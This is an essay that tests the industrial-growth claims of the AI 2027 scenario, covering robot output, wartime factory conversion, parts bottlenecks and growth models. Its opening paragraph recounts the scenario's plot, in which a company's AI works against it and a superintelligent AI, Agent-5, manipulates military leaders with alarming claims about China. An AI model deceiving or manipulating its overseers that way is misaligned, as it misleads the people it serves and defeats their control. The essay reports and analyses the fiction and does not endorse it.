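The story splits in October 2027, when researchers at a fictional American company find signs that their AI is working against them. In the "race" ending, the company keeps using it. By mid-2028 its successor, Agent-5, is superintelligent and has won the trust of the American government. Agent-5 persuades military leaders that China is building terrifying weapons and promises them weapons to match, while Chinese AIs make the same case in Beijing.

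To build up faster, both countries create special economic zones, where an AI acts as central planner and the government waives red tape. Investors put in trillions of dollars. Human workers build the factories, with Agent-5 instructing them through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Some of the new capacity makes weapons or consumer goods, but most of it is used to build more capacity. By the end of 2028, the zones produce a million new robots a month.

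The scenario compares this to the conversion of civilian factories in the Second World War, except that the converted factories make robots, which help build better factories, which then make better robots. In the scenario's notes, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that conversion would happen about five times as fast as it did in the war. They call this a reasonable guess but stress that they are very uncertain.

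| Claim | Start date | Threshold and unit | Implied speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons "within a few months" | Agent-5's promise, around mid-2028 | Enough weapons to resist China, with no number | A lag of perhaps 3 to 6 months |
| A million robots a month | Superintelligence in early 2028, or the zones around mid-2028 | 1 million a month, type unspecified | A lag of 6 to 12 months |
| Conversion five times faster than in the war | The decision to convert | Unspecified | A fifth of the wartime lag |
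| A zone economy that doubles in about a year | Some time after the zones exist | Twice the original size, presumably by value | An annual multiplier of 2, or more with outside trade |

The weapons claim is the vaguest of these. Agent-5 offers weapons "capable of resisting whatever China can produce within a few months", where "within a few months" could mean either when the weapons will be delivered or how long China has to produce its own. Kokotajlo and Lifland give five examples: undersea drones that tail submarines, small attack drones that need no radio signal, and versions of Agent-5 for intelligence analysis, command and espionage. The last three are software and need no new weapons factory. Only the undersea drones come with a quantity, "perhaps a few thousand". A measurable version of the claim would be that the navy receives 3,000 undersea drones within six months of ordering them,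 a far larger achievement than delivering one working prototype in that time.

### What "five times faster" means in months

Kokotajlo and Lifland do not say which wartime lag they mean. American munitions output peaked 42 months after Roosevelt called for 50,000 aircraft and 23 months after Pearl Harbor.

| American wartime lag | Months | Five times faster | Three times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
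| May 1940 to peak | 42 | 8.4 | 14 |
| May 1940 to half of peak | 26 | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Pearl Harbor to peak | 23 | 4.6 | 7.7 |
| Pearl Harbor to half of peak | 7 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Decision to a bomber an hour | 36 | 7.2 | 12 |

The last row and the last column come from Alexander, who gave a different calculation in Patel's interview *2027 Intelligence Explosion* (2025). The fastest conversion the team could find was of American car factories to bomber production, which took about three years from the decision to a rate of one bomber an hour. Alexander called the wartime effort "a comedy of errors" and thought that superintelligence could do it three times as fast, in about a year, if everything went right.

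Both versions can reach a million robots a month by the end of 2028, but their starting points differ. Alexander's year begins when the superintelligences first want robots, around the start of 2028. If it began with the zones in mid-2028 instead, the buildup would take only about six months, six times faster than his bomber case. The bomber case also involved more than conversion, since Alexander describes a giant new factory in the middle of nowhere, with workers' housing going up alongside it.

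The fairest start date for a peacetime economy is May 1940, and counting from then, "five times faster" means a peak after about 8 months. Counting from Pearl Harbor gives less than 5 months, but the zones would then need a build-up like the one before the attack, which the story doesn't include.

The claim also implies a growth rate. American munitions output rose 20-fold between September 1940 and December 1943, doubling about every 9 months. The same rise in a fifth of the time would mean doubling every 1.8 months. Output would then grow about 100-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, because dividing the doubling time by five raises the annual multiplier to the fifth power rather than multiplying it by five.

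### What counts as a robot

A million robots a month is 12 million a year. Whether that is a lot depends on the kind of robot, as Denain and Rivière's estimates of world robot output in 2025 show.

| Type | Output in 2025 | Rise needed to reach 12 million a year | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 750-fold | 9.6 |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 148-fold | 7.2 |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 21-fold | 4.4 |
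| Drones | 16 million | None | 0 |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | None | 0 |

If the claim counts only humanoids, it requires a new industry hundreds of times the size of today's. If it counts any machine that moves by itself, the world had already passed the claimed rate before the scenario came out. The world made about 49 million drones and wheeled robots in 2025, roughly four times that rate.

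Kokotajlo later said, in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez (2025), that "robots" included factory robots, autonomous vehicles, and mining and construction robots, as well as humanoids. The zones would also need machine tools and equipment for processing ore. This broader mix of machines makes more sense as a plan for building factories, but it makes the number harder to test. No one publishes a baseline for that mix, and a car factory would count as a robot factory after the fairly small changes needed to make self-driving cars.

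Counting units would also hide most of the difference in industrial effort. A million 4-kilogram vacuum cleaners weigh 4,000 tons, while a million two-ton vehicles weigh 2 million tons, 500 times as much. A fair count would weight each type by cost or labour hours, as with rifles and bombers.

The claim is most demanding for humanoids. Denain and Rivière assume that output will reach roughly 200,000 a year by the end of 2027. Reaching 12 million would then take a 60-fold rise, or 5.9 doublings. If that growth is spread over all of 2028, output has to double every two months, close to the 1.8 months implied by "five times faster". If the rapid growth begins only in mid-2028, output has to double about every five weeks. The humanoid and conversion claims therefore agree fairly well, provided the build-up starts early in the year. A package made up largely of vehicles would need much slower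 growth.

### Doubling a zone economy

The claimed growth once the robots exist is one doubling a year. American munitions output grew faster in 1941 and 1942, doubling every six to eight months. But munitions plants could take steel, power and workers from the rest of the economy. An autonomous zone would have to expand its own mines, power stations and toolmakers as fast as its factories, so the claim covers many more industries than the wartime figure does.

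In the story, the zones grow faster than autonomous zones would because they can buy from the ordinary economy. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect this to help most early on, when the zones are small and the human economy still has plenty to "cannibalize". They describe overall economic growth as accelerating by about 1.5 orders of magnitude within a few years. Starting from a doubling time of 20 years, that gives a new doubling time of 20 / 10^1.5 = 0.63 years, or about 7.6 months.

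A doubling time also needs a starting size, which the scenario does not give. Suppose the zones make up 1 per cent of the world economy at the end of 2028 and the rest stays the same size. At one doubling a year, the zones would match the rest in mid-2035. To match the rest by early 2030, when the robot economy in the story has spread across large parts of the ocean, they would have to double about every ten weeks. Either the zones start much larger than 1 per cent, or growth speeds up a great deal after 2028.

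The authors do expect it to speed up. One of their reference points is that a car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that Tesla's Shanghai plant makes about 1.5 million tons of cars annually. The plant weighs about 600,000 tons if the Empire State Building's weight is scaled up by floor area, so it would make its own weight in under five months. However, this comparison covers only one assembly plant, and an economy that doubled would also have to reproduce the steel mills and parts makers that supply it. It also measures output in cars, which cannot assemble another car factory.

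As an upper limit on economic growth, Kokotajlo pointed Rodriguez to grass, which doubles every few weeks, and algae, which double within hours. An economy that doubled every three weeks would grow more than 150,000-fold in a year. Kokotajlo said physics might eventually allow such rates, but growth would not start that fast.

### How likely the authors think it is

Alexander told Patel there was "only like 20% chance" of events moving as fast as in the scenario. He said the speed was Kokotajlo's estimate, which he found plausible enough to prepare for but which was not his own median. In *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post from the launch, he called the scenario "80th percentile fast" and wrote that he and other members of the team expected a later intelligence explosion and slower automation. One participant in the discussion under *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a commentary on the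 scenario, wrote that, with one possible exception, nobody connected with the project seemed to expect things to go as fast as depicted.

Alexander's 20 per cent is for the whole scenario, including the arrival of superintelligence by early 2028, and not only for industry converting in a year. If someone gave superintelligence by that date a 40 per cent chance, 20 per cent for the whole scenario would imply a 50 per cent chance of the industrial part once superintelligence existed. For someone certain of superintelligence by then, it would imply only 20 per cent. Testing a claim about factories requires this conditional probability, which can't be worked out from Alexander's remark.

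Kokotajlo was more confident. He told Patel that he was "relatively bullish" on getting a robot economy within a year, though he thought learning to build the new technologies could take several years, or less than one. Patel guessed about 2040, roughly ten years later than in the scenario. But Patel was answering a question about a different threshold, when the robot economy could carry on if every human died. A country could make a million robots a month long before that, while still depending on human miners and repair workers. Part of the disagreement over whether a robot economy takes one year or ten may come from people picturing different end points.

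### Other scenarios in the same units

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), an earlier set of essays by another former OpenAI researcher, measures the build-up as a share of the economy. Aschenbrenner expected AI investment to reach about $1 trillion a year by 2027, or roughly 3 per cent of American GDP. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each peaked at about 0.4 per cent. He also cited British railway investment in the 1840s, which totalled about 40 per cent of one year's GDP over the decade, an average of around 4 per cent a year.

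These comparisons support the claim that a country could afford such a programme. At 3 per cent of GDP, it would take one-fourteenth of the share that the United States spent on the war in 1943. But like the military burden, this share measures the size of the effort, not its speed. Aschenbrenner was less precise about speed, suggesting that the economy could grow by 30 per cent a year or more, and quite possibly double several times a year.

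In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo heads, published another scenario, *AI 2040*, which recommends what governments should do. In its "Plan A", the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), its authors give something like this a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening.

Even on the slowed path, the economy grows extremely fast. Rodriguez and Cox report GDP growth of about 85 per cent by 2032–33, presumably a yearly rate, and a negotiated cap of one doubling a year. A reader's comment under the AI Futures Project's announcement quotes a footnote in which world GDP grows roughly 200-fold during the 2030s.

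| Scenario | What grows | Claimed growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, lower figure | Economy | 30 per cent a year | 32 months |
| *AI 2040*, whole decade | World GDP | About 200-fold in ten years | 16 months |
| *AI 2040*, 2032–33 | GDP | 85 per cent a year | 14 months |
| *AI 2040*, negotiated cap | National economies | One doubling a year | 12 months |
| *AI 2027*, autonomous zones | Zone economy | One doubling a year | 12 months |
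| *AI 2027*, overall | Economic growth | 1.5 orders of magnitude faster | 7.6 months |

The doubling times in the two scenarios are similar but differ in scope. In *AI 2027*, a doubling time of about a year applies to new zones that could start small. In *AI 2040*, a similar doubling time applies to the whole world's output, including services, and without superintelligence. In this respect *AI 2040* makes the bolder economic claim, even though it is the more cautious plan. Its growth figures come from the authors' own economic model, so they reflect that model's assumptions and don't independently support *AI 2027*.

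### Why later dates leave the speed unchanged

The *AI 2027* authors have changed their dates several times. While they were writing the scenario, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion went from 2027 to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten. When he spoke to Rodriguez in September 2025, his median for AGI was 2029. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the scenario explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year, and that their medians had been somewhat later. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) announced a tentative plan to revise the forecasts every quarter, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, reports slightly shorter timelines. These dates aren't all directly comparable, because an intelligence explosion, AGI and superintelligence are different milestones.

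Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that his later date was based on an improved forecasting model and two studies by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. One study measured the length of the coding tasks that AI could complete, and the other found that AI assistants had slowed experienced programmers down. This evidence bears on when superintelligence might arrive, but hardly at all on how long a car factory would then take to convert.

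Moving the start and end of a lag by the same two years doesn't change its length. If superintelligence arrives at the start of 2030, production at the scenario's speed would reach a million robots a month at the end of 2030. Another scenario, *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, has a later date in its title, but the speed of conversion afterwards can't be inferred from that date. Likewise, counting robots in December 2028 will test the claimed speed only if superintelligence has arrived by about the start of that year.

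The choice of AI milestone affects the lag much more. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, written in June 2026, Alexander estimates how long it will take to get from AI that can do 90 per cent of knowledge work to AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90 per cent of fields. He gives a 25 per cent chance that it takes less than a year and a 50 per cent chance that it takes less than four. Counting from the earlier milestone could therefore add years to the lag, even if factories convert just as fast.

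However, a later start would make the robot threshold easier to reach. If humanoid output were 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 and then doubled every nine months, it would be about 1.3 million a year by the end of 2029. To reach 12 million within the next year, output would have to grow ninefold, doubling every 3.7 months. If the build-up began at the start of 2028 instead, output would have to double every two months.

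## Testing whether mobilization could take months

An AI that shortens one part of a lag leaves the rest as long as before. Suppose AI could remove a fraction f of the time between a decision and volume production, but had no effect on the remainder. The lag would shrink to 1 − f of its old length, so the largest possible speed-up is

1 / (1 − f).

Converting factories five times faster than in the Second World War, as the notes to *AI 2027* estimate, therefore requires f to be at least 0.8, and 0.8 is enough only if the compressible work takes no time. If AI did that work ten times faster, f would have to be about 0.89.

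A hypothetical programme needs 8 months of planning and contracting, then 10 months of construction. If AI makes the first stage ten times faster, the programme takes 0.8 + 10 = 10.8 months instead of 18, a 1.7-fold speedup. Eliminating the first stage would raise the speedup only to 1.8-fold. With the first stage at 0.8 months, the builders would have to cut construction from 10 months to 2.8 to finish in 3.6 months, a fifth of the original time.

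In practice, stages overlap, so their durations can't simply be added up. If a firm orders its machine tools before signing the contract, some of the paperwork gets done while it waits for the tools, so AI would save less time by speeding up that paperwork. But an AI planner might find ways to overlap stages that people carry out one after another.

We don't know how large f was in the war, and Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, has given conflicting descriptions of the evidence. His version of the claim, that a three-year bomber programme could be done in one year, needs an f of at least two-thirds. When he called the wartime effort a comedy of errors, he implied that much of the delay was avoidable. But in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, he credits the speed of the Willow Run bomber plant to near-unlimited money, government support, talented managers and Ford's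 existing ability to build and staff factories. If Willow Run already had all of these, superintelligence would have less to add. Alexander also writes there that he is sceptical of a one-year conversion.

### How fast people can build and refit factories

The physical stages set a minimum time for mobilization, and recent factories suggest roughly what it is. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in 8 months. Denain and Rivière think a new robot factory in China would take 6 to 9 months if cost were no constraint, although 10 to 12 is more usual. In most Western countries a comparable project takes two years or more.

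The gap between China and the West is a rough measure of the avoidable delay in a Western project. If an American builder could match the Chinese pace, a two-year project would go 2.7 to 4 times faster. Waiving permits alone would probably save less time, because Chinese builders also have nearby suppliers and more recent experience. The same speedup can't be assumed in comparisons with the 1940s, because American builders then probably faced fewer of today's delays.

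Refitting an existing plant is the quicker route in the West. Denain and Rivière estimate that fully retooling an American car assembly plant takes 6 to 10 months. They cite Ford's 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville, which switched from petrol to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months. Alexander expects superintelligences to start with existing car factories and human workers, and to move into special economic zones later. Switching from cars to robots is a bigger change than switching from one kind of car to another, so it may take longer than the Louisville conversion.

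Given these conversion times, if refitting began at the start of 2028, the first converted plants would open between July and November, leaving two to six months before the deadline to reach a million robots a month. If refitting began in mid-2028, when the zones are created in the scenario, the first plants would open between January and May 2029, after the deadline.

### Floor space and gear reducers

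Making a million humanoid robots a month would require a lot of factory space. Denain and Rivière start from RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot plant where the robot maker Agility produces between 150 and 500 humanoids a year and aims for 10,000. They assume the plant could achieve about 60 per cent of that target, or 0.09 humanoids per square foot a year. Car factories make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot a year, so the assumption is reasonable, but no humanoid factory has come close to that rate yet.

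At that density, 12 million humanoids a year would require about 133 million square feet, or 44 plants the size of the Louisville plant. The American aircraft industry added about 154 million square feet between the pre-war years and 1943. An economy can evidently build or convert that much space, but the wartime expansion took several years.

Finding workers looks like a smaller problem. Denain and Rivière estimate that 40,000 people could build the factories for 10 million humanoids a year, and another 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. Few of the jobs need advanced skills, so the staff could train during construction.

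Parts are harder to get, especially precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid contains 20 to 40 reducers. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and the design Denain and Rivière use needs six, so current output could supply 500,000 humanoids a year. The table shows their ceiling on humanoid production for each part and the increase needed to reach 12 million.

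| Part | Humanoids a year that current output could supply | Increase needed for 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 24-fold |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 24-fold |
| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 | 12-fold |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 | 10-fold |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 | 8-fold |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 | 2.6-fold |

The ceilings are generous in one respect, because they treat the entire world supply as available for robots. But they may be too low for parts other than reducers, because manufacturers publish little about their output.

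None of these ceilings is permanent. Reducers need tolerances of micrometres, which is demanding but far easier than making computer chips, and their factories don't need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 without any special effort, and consider a 10- to 30-fold rise plausible after a surge in demand. Making a million humanoids a month would require a 24-fold rise, which is within that range, but their estimate is for about three years and the scenario allows one at most.

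Robot design could raise or lower the ceiling. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if most makers adopted hands that complex, each robot could need at least three times as many reducers. But warehouse work doesn't need such hands, and better software has already let robots do precise tasks with simple grippers. A superintelligent designer might go further and avoid scarce parts altogether. This seems the most promising way to use intelligence to get around a physical limit, though a new design would need its own tooling and testing.

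#### What Epoch AI expects by 2030

Denain and Rivière combine these limits in a projection that assumes robots become able to do most manual work and demand jumps at the end of 2027. Production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 then seems "clearly achievable", and 5 to 10 million seems plausible if the reducer makers expand aggressively and several waves of factories open on time. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. Much of 2028 is spent building capacity, which leaves only about two years of rapid output growth.

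Their projection from wartime growth rates is higher, at 10 to 30 million a year. The estimate based on factories and parts deserves more weight because it includes the delay before the first new plant opens.

The latest output figure they give is about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, with production doubling every six months. Extrapolating at that pace gives about 64,000 for 2026. Most buyers so far want humanoids for research or publicity, so recent growth is weak evidence about demand for useful ones.

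This projection does not by itself refute *AI 2027*, because Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human engineers and managers run the expansion, and they mostly set aside robots that help to build robots. In the scenario, superintelligent AI manages the expansion throughout. Their upper plausible figure of 10 million a year is close to the scenario's 12 million, but it comes three years after the surge in demand. Superintelligent managers would have to reach in one year roughly the output that human managers might, with some luck, reach in three.

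Of the two omissions, management probably matters more in the first year. If 40,000 to 120,000 people can run enough factories for 10 million humanoids, labor isn't a tight constraint, and replacing those people with robots would help little. Robots could keep reducer plants running at night, but they can't shorten the wait for a machine tool that nobody has made yet. Denain and Rivière also expect robots to speed up production only after a large number are at work.

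### The case for an industrial explosion

The most complete case for rapid growth comes from people who expect it to build up over several years. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe three stages. First, AI directs human workers. Then robots replace the workers and can collectively make more robots and factories. Finally, microscopic machines build things from very small parts, which could be much faster because small objects take less time to make. Davidson and Hadshar call the work a rough research note.

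The first stage resembles the early zones of *AI 2027*. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that it could raise physical output about tenfold. Better guidance might double each worker's productivity, better organization might triple each firm's productivity, and office workers who move to manual jobs might double the workforce. Multiplied together, these gains give a factor of 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round down to 10.

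A tenfold rise in output seems too high for a short period. The best firms may owe part of their lead to better workers, so the first two gains probably overlap. Doubling the workforce would also require more machines, or at least more shifts on the existing ones. Even if single-shift factories began working around the clock, they would need to produce 2.4 times as much per hour to raise output tenfold, and they would need enough materials to match. Many plants already run more than one shift, so they have less to gain from longer hours.

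For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate how long the stock of robots would take to double. One of their methods is to compare the value of factories and machines with the value of what they produce. American manufacturers created about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital (both figures are in billions in the note, evidently a slip). If all that value went into new capital, the stock would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think superhuman management could make this two to four times faster, and conclude that the first doubling would take about a year or less.

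Davidson and Hadshar's other method is to estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. A robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year would take 5 months. They lengthen the doubling time to one or two years because new factories cost more than rented space and hurried construction costs more than slow construction. They then shorten it to about a year because AI would replace expensive human engineers. They are right to give this method less weight, because earning the price of a robot doesn't guarantee that another can be built. If every reducer is already in use, more money only bids up the price.

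Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubles. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings and the first doubling takes a year, the first three doublings would take 3 years, the next three 18 months and the three after that 9 months. Growth would become extremely fast within about five years, but the number of robots would only double in the first year.

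Their note also conflicts with the robot claim in *AI 2027*. They write that producing millions of humanoids would take years, even after someone develops a perfect one. Yet *AI 2027* says it basically agrees with Forethought's earlier report on the industrial explosion. The agreement seems to concern the eventual speed of growth more than the first year.

### An input-output model of an automated economy

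Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, has estimated that eventual speed in more detail. His multi-part study, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) recounts how American military planners later used it to study how fast industry could remobilize for a war with the Soviet Union.

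Binder supposes that robots and AI do all the work but that factories otherwise use the methods of 2017. He then asks how fast the economy could grow if it put all its output into making more capital. For an economy with a single product, the answer is

g = (1 − a) / k − δ,

where g is the yearly growth rate, a is the share of output that production uses up, k is the capital needed for one unit of yearly output, and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year.

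Suppose production uses up half of output, each unit of yearly output needs one unit of capital, and a tenth of the capital wears out each year. Then the growth rate g is 0.5 / 1 − 0.1 = 0.4, and output doubles in ln 2 / 0.4 = 1.7 years. If the factories run twice as many hours, they need half as much capital per unit of output. That raises g to 0.9 and cuts the doubling time to about 9 months. Binder's model does the same calculation for about 400 industries at once and finds the mix of industries that lets all of them grow together at the highest rate.

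His fastest realistic case assumes emergency staffing, with plants open around the clock except during maintenance and other unavoidable stops. Each row of the table keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Growth rate per year | Doubling time, years |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| Mining and energy need twice as much capital | 0.70 | 1.0 |
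| New plant takes time to start producing | 0.59 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 |

The cost of robots has little effect on the doubling time, because factories, machinery and power plants make up most of the capital. Binder assumes each robot body costs $30,000. If bodies and the computing power needed to replace a worker both cost ten times as much as he assumes, the doubling time in the second row rises only to 1.5 years.

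The emergency case relies on plant managers' answers to the Census Bureau, which assume ample labour and materials. That assumption matters less here than in an estimate for today's arms industry, because the model also expands the supplying industries. But if managers overestimate what their own machines can produce, the modelled growth rate will be too high.

#### Why the steady rate says little about the first year

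Binder's growth rate applies only once the economy has the right mix of industries. Today's economy produces a lot of health care, housing and retail services, which can't be used to make machine tools. In the fastest-growing mix, machinery's share of American output would rise from 1.1 per cent now to 17 per cent, and that of primary metals from 0.6 to 7 per cent.

If machinery output doubled every six months while all other output stayed the same, it would grow 16-fold in two years, but the whole economy would be only about a sixth larger. A model of the economy's final mix of output leaves out this transition period.

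In a comment posted under the name djbinder, Binder distinguishes between growth from the equipment that exists today and growth with equipment chosen to grow fast, and says that the first part of his study is about the latter. He also assumes that engineers have already finished developing the robots and the AI that runs them.

The second part of the study follows the change from today's mix. In Binder's summary, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. That is growth of about 19 per cent a year at first and 41 per cent afterwards. Generation grows slowly because power plants need a lot of capital and electricity is already a large part of the economy. Robot output, meanwhile, rises from near zero to tens of millions within a few years.

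Neither number directly tests *AI 2027*'s claims about its zones. A small zone can buy power from the existing grid, so it could double in a year while national electricity output rose by a fifth. The four-year figure is a better test of claims about growth in the whole economy.

A forum user who reposted Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. This criticism seems right, because the model calculates what follows from full automation, and most of the disagreement is about whether and when full automation will happen.

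Some economists expect the hardest tasks to hold back the rest. In the preliminary paper *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) call these tasks "weak links" and argue that they limit explosive growth. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because people freed from the other tasks could do the remaining one. His figure comes from the stage formula with f at 0.95. The reply is persuasive over a decade but weak over a few months, because some tasks take longer to learn. For example, a former office worker can't learn to align precision gear-cutting machines by next month, even with good instructions.

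### Objections on construction, materials, permits and learning

Construction delays are a far bigger problem for a months-scale claim than for a claim of yearly doubling. In Binder's model, lengthening the average wait for new structures from three months to two years raises the doubling time only from about 12 months to 17, if equipment takes about five weeks. Because builders commit materials gradually, a two-year average wait corresponds to about four years of construction. The same delay would rule out reaching a million robots a month within a year.

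Binder replies that robot crews working day and night might finish a large factory in three to six months. Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days, so the slower end of that range has a precedent. However, the first robot factories must be built before robot crews exist, and specialized equipment can take more than a year to arrive. It may also not work properly when it arrives, as happened at the Army's shell plant in Mesquite.

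The main difficulty with the robot claim is turning ordinary metal into enough precise parts. A shortage of raw materials is a weak objection. At 60 kilograms each, 12 million humanoids would weigh 720,000 tons, about half the weight of the cars that Tesla's Shanghai plant makes in a year, according to the estimate in the notes to *AI 2027*.

Materials matter more once the whole economy has doubled a few times. Binder expects mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc to need two to three times as much capital per ton as they do now, but mining is such a small part of output that the growth rate would fall by only about 0.02. Oil is a more serious constraint, since building four times today's capital would use up most of the recoverable reserves. An economy that ran entirely on electricity from solar panels and batteries would double in about 1.5 years at emergency staffing, compared with 0.9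 years with today's fuels. The notes to *AI 2027* propose overcoming material limits with seabed mining and new ways to process ore, but these would also take years to build unless superintelligence sped that up too.

The scenario assumes that governments waive permits inside the zones. This is possible, since governments have done comparable things in wartime, but it is a separate political event that has to happen in the right month. Forethought, summarizing Binder's interview, claims roughly annual doubling even under heavy regulation. Binder argues that a state or country that refuses robots will lose industry to one that accepts them. That may explain why regulation would fail to stop the build-out in the long run, but it doesn't help a programme with a one-year deadline, because a company that moves to a friendlier state still has to build there.

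A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* cites factories and regulatory approval as reasons robots will spread slowly. The speaker expects 10 to 20 years between a working humanoid prototype and 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots. This forecast is about the total number of robots, while *AI 2027* gives a production rate of a million a month. At a constant million a month, the first 100 million robots would take more than eight years to make, so the speaker could be right about the total even if factories reached that rate fairly early.

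Learning by doing helps a new product most, but it can't help much while workers are still installing the machines, because it comes from making robots. If cumulative output rose from 200,000 humanoids to 12 million and costs fell by 20 per cent with each doubling, the cost of each robot would drop by almost three-quarters. But most of those 12 million would come at the end of the build-up, after the most difficult months.

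AI might learn faster than people do. It could test a production line in simulation, watch every worker through a camera and send a correction to every factory the same day. This could reduce the early loss of productivity that usually follows a change of product. It would help less with faults that only appear in finished goods, such as a gear that wears out after a thousand hours, because someone has to run the gear that long to find the fault. Running many gears at once gives more data, but the first result still takes six weeks.

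### Judging the claims

Industry is unlikely to convert five times faster than it did in World War II. If the wartime build-up is dated from May 1940, a fivefold speedup would mean reaching peak output in about 8 months, and refitting one car plant already takes 6 to 10. A threefold speedup, with a peak at about 14 months, is more plausible if governments remove obstacles and the first plants are chosen well. If the build-up is dated from Pearl Harbor, a fivefold speedup would mean reaching the peak in less than 5 months, which none of this evidence supports unless the new build-up has started beforehand. Companies could do some of that work by expanding reducer production before superintelligence arrives, but the conversion would then have begun before the official start date.

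A million humanoids a month by the end of 2028 is very unlikely, even if superintelligence arrives at the start of that year. Factories and reducer makers would both have to expand enormously within months, and the target would be missed if either failed. The same rate looks possible early in the 2030s if demand jumps enough. If "robots" includes small drones and vacuum cleaners, the world was already making more than a million a month before the scenario appeared. For a mix of vehicles, factory robots and construction machines, which Kokotajlo says he meant, the claim's plausibility falls between these two cases and depends on how many converted car plants count.

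The claim that weapons could be ready within months ranges from the scenario's most believable to its least, depending on the weapon. Superintelligent software for intelligence analysis or command needs no new factory. Small attack drones are also plausible, because makers can expand in workshops and already produce millions a year. Denain and Rivière think drone production of all kinds could reach 100 to 200 million a year by the end of 2030 without hitting especially hard limits. Building a few thousand undersea drones within six months would probably require an existing production line for something very similar. The scenario also has both countries "bristling" in 2029 with new long-range nuclear missiles and interceptors to stop them. The interceptors are the hardest weapons to fit into that timeline, because those of the Patriot class take 25 to 51 months to manufacture.

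Binder's model, the best available, is consistent with an autonomous economy that doubles every year, provided that robots can do all the work, the right mix of industries already exists and people consume little of the output. Yearly doubling is a poor forecast for the whole economy in the first year, because Binder's figures suggest that electricity would take about four years to double. *AI 2027* describes growth that would double the whole economy every 7.6 months. Binder's model doesn't reach that speed when it includes mining costs and construction delays, even if every plant runs all 168 hours of the week, so the scenario needs much better technology as well as more robots.
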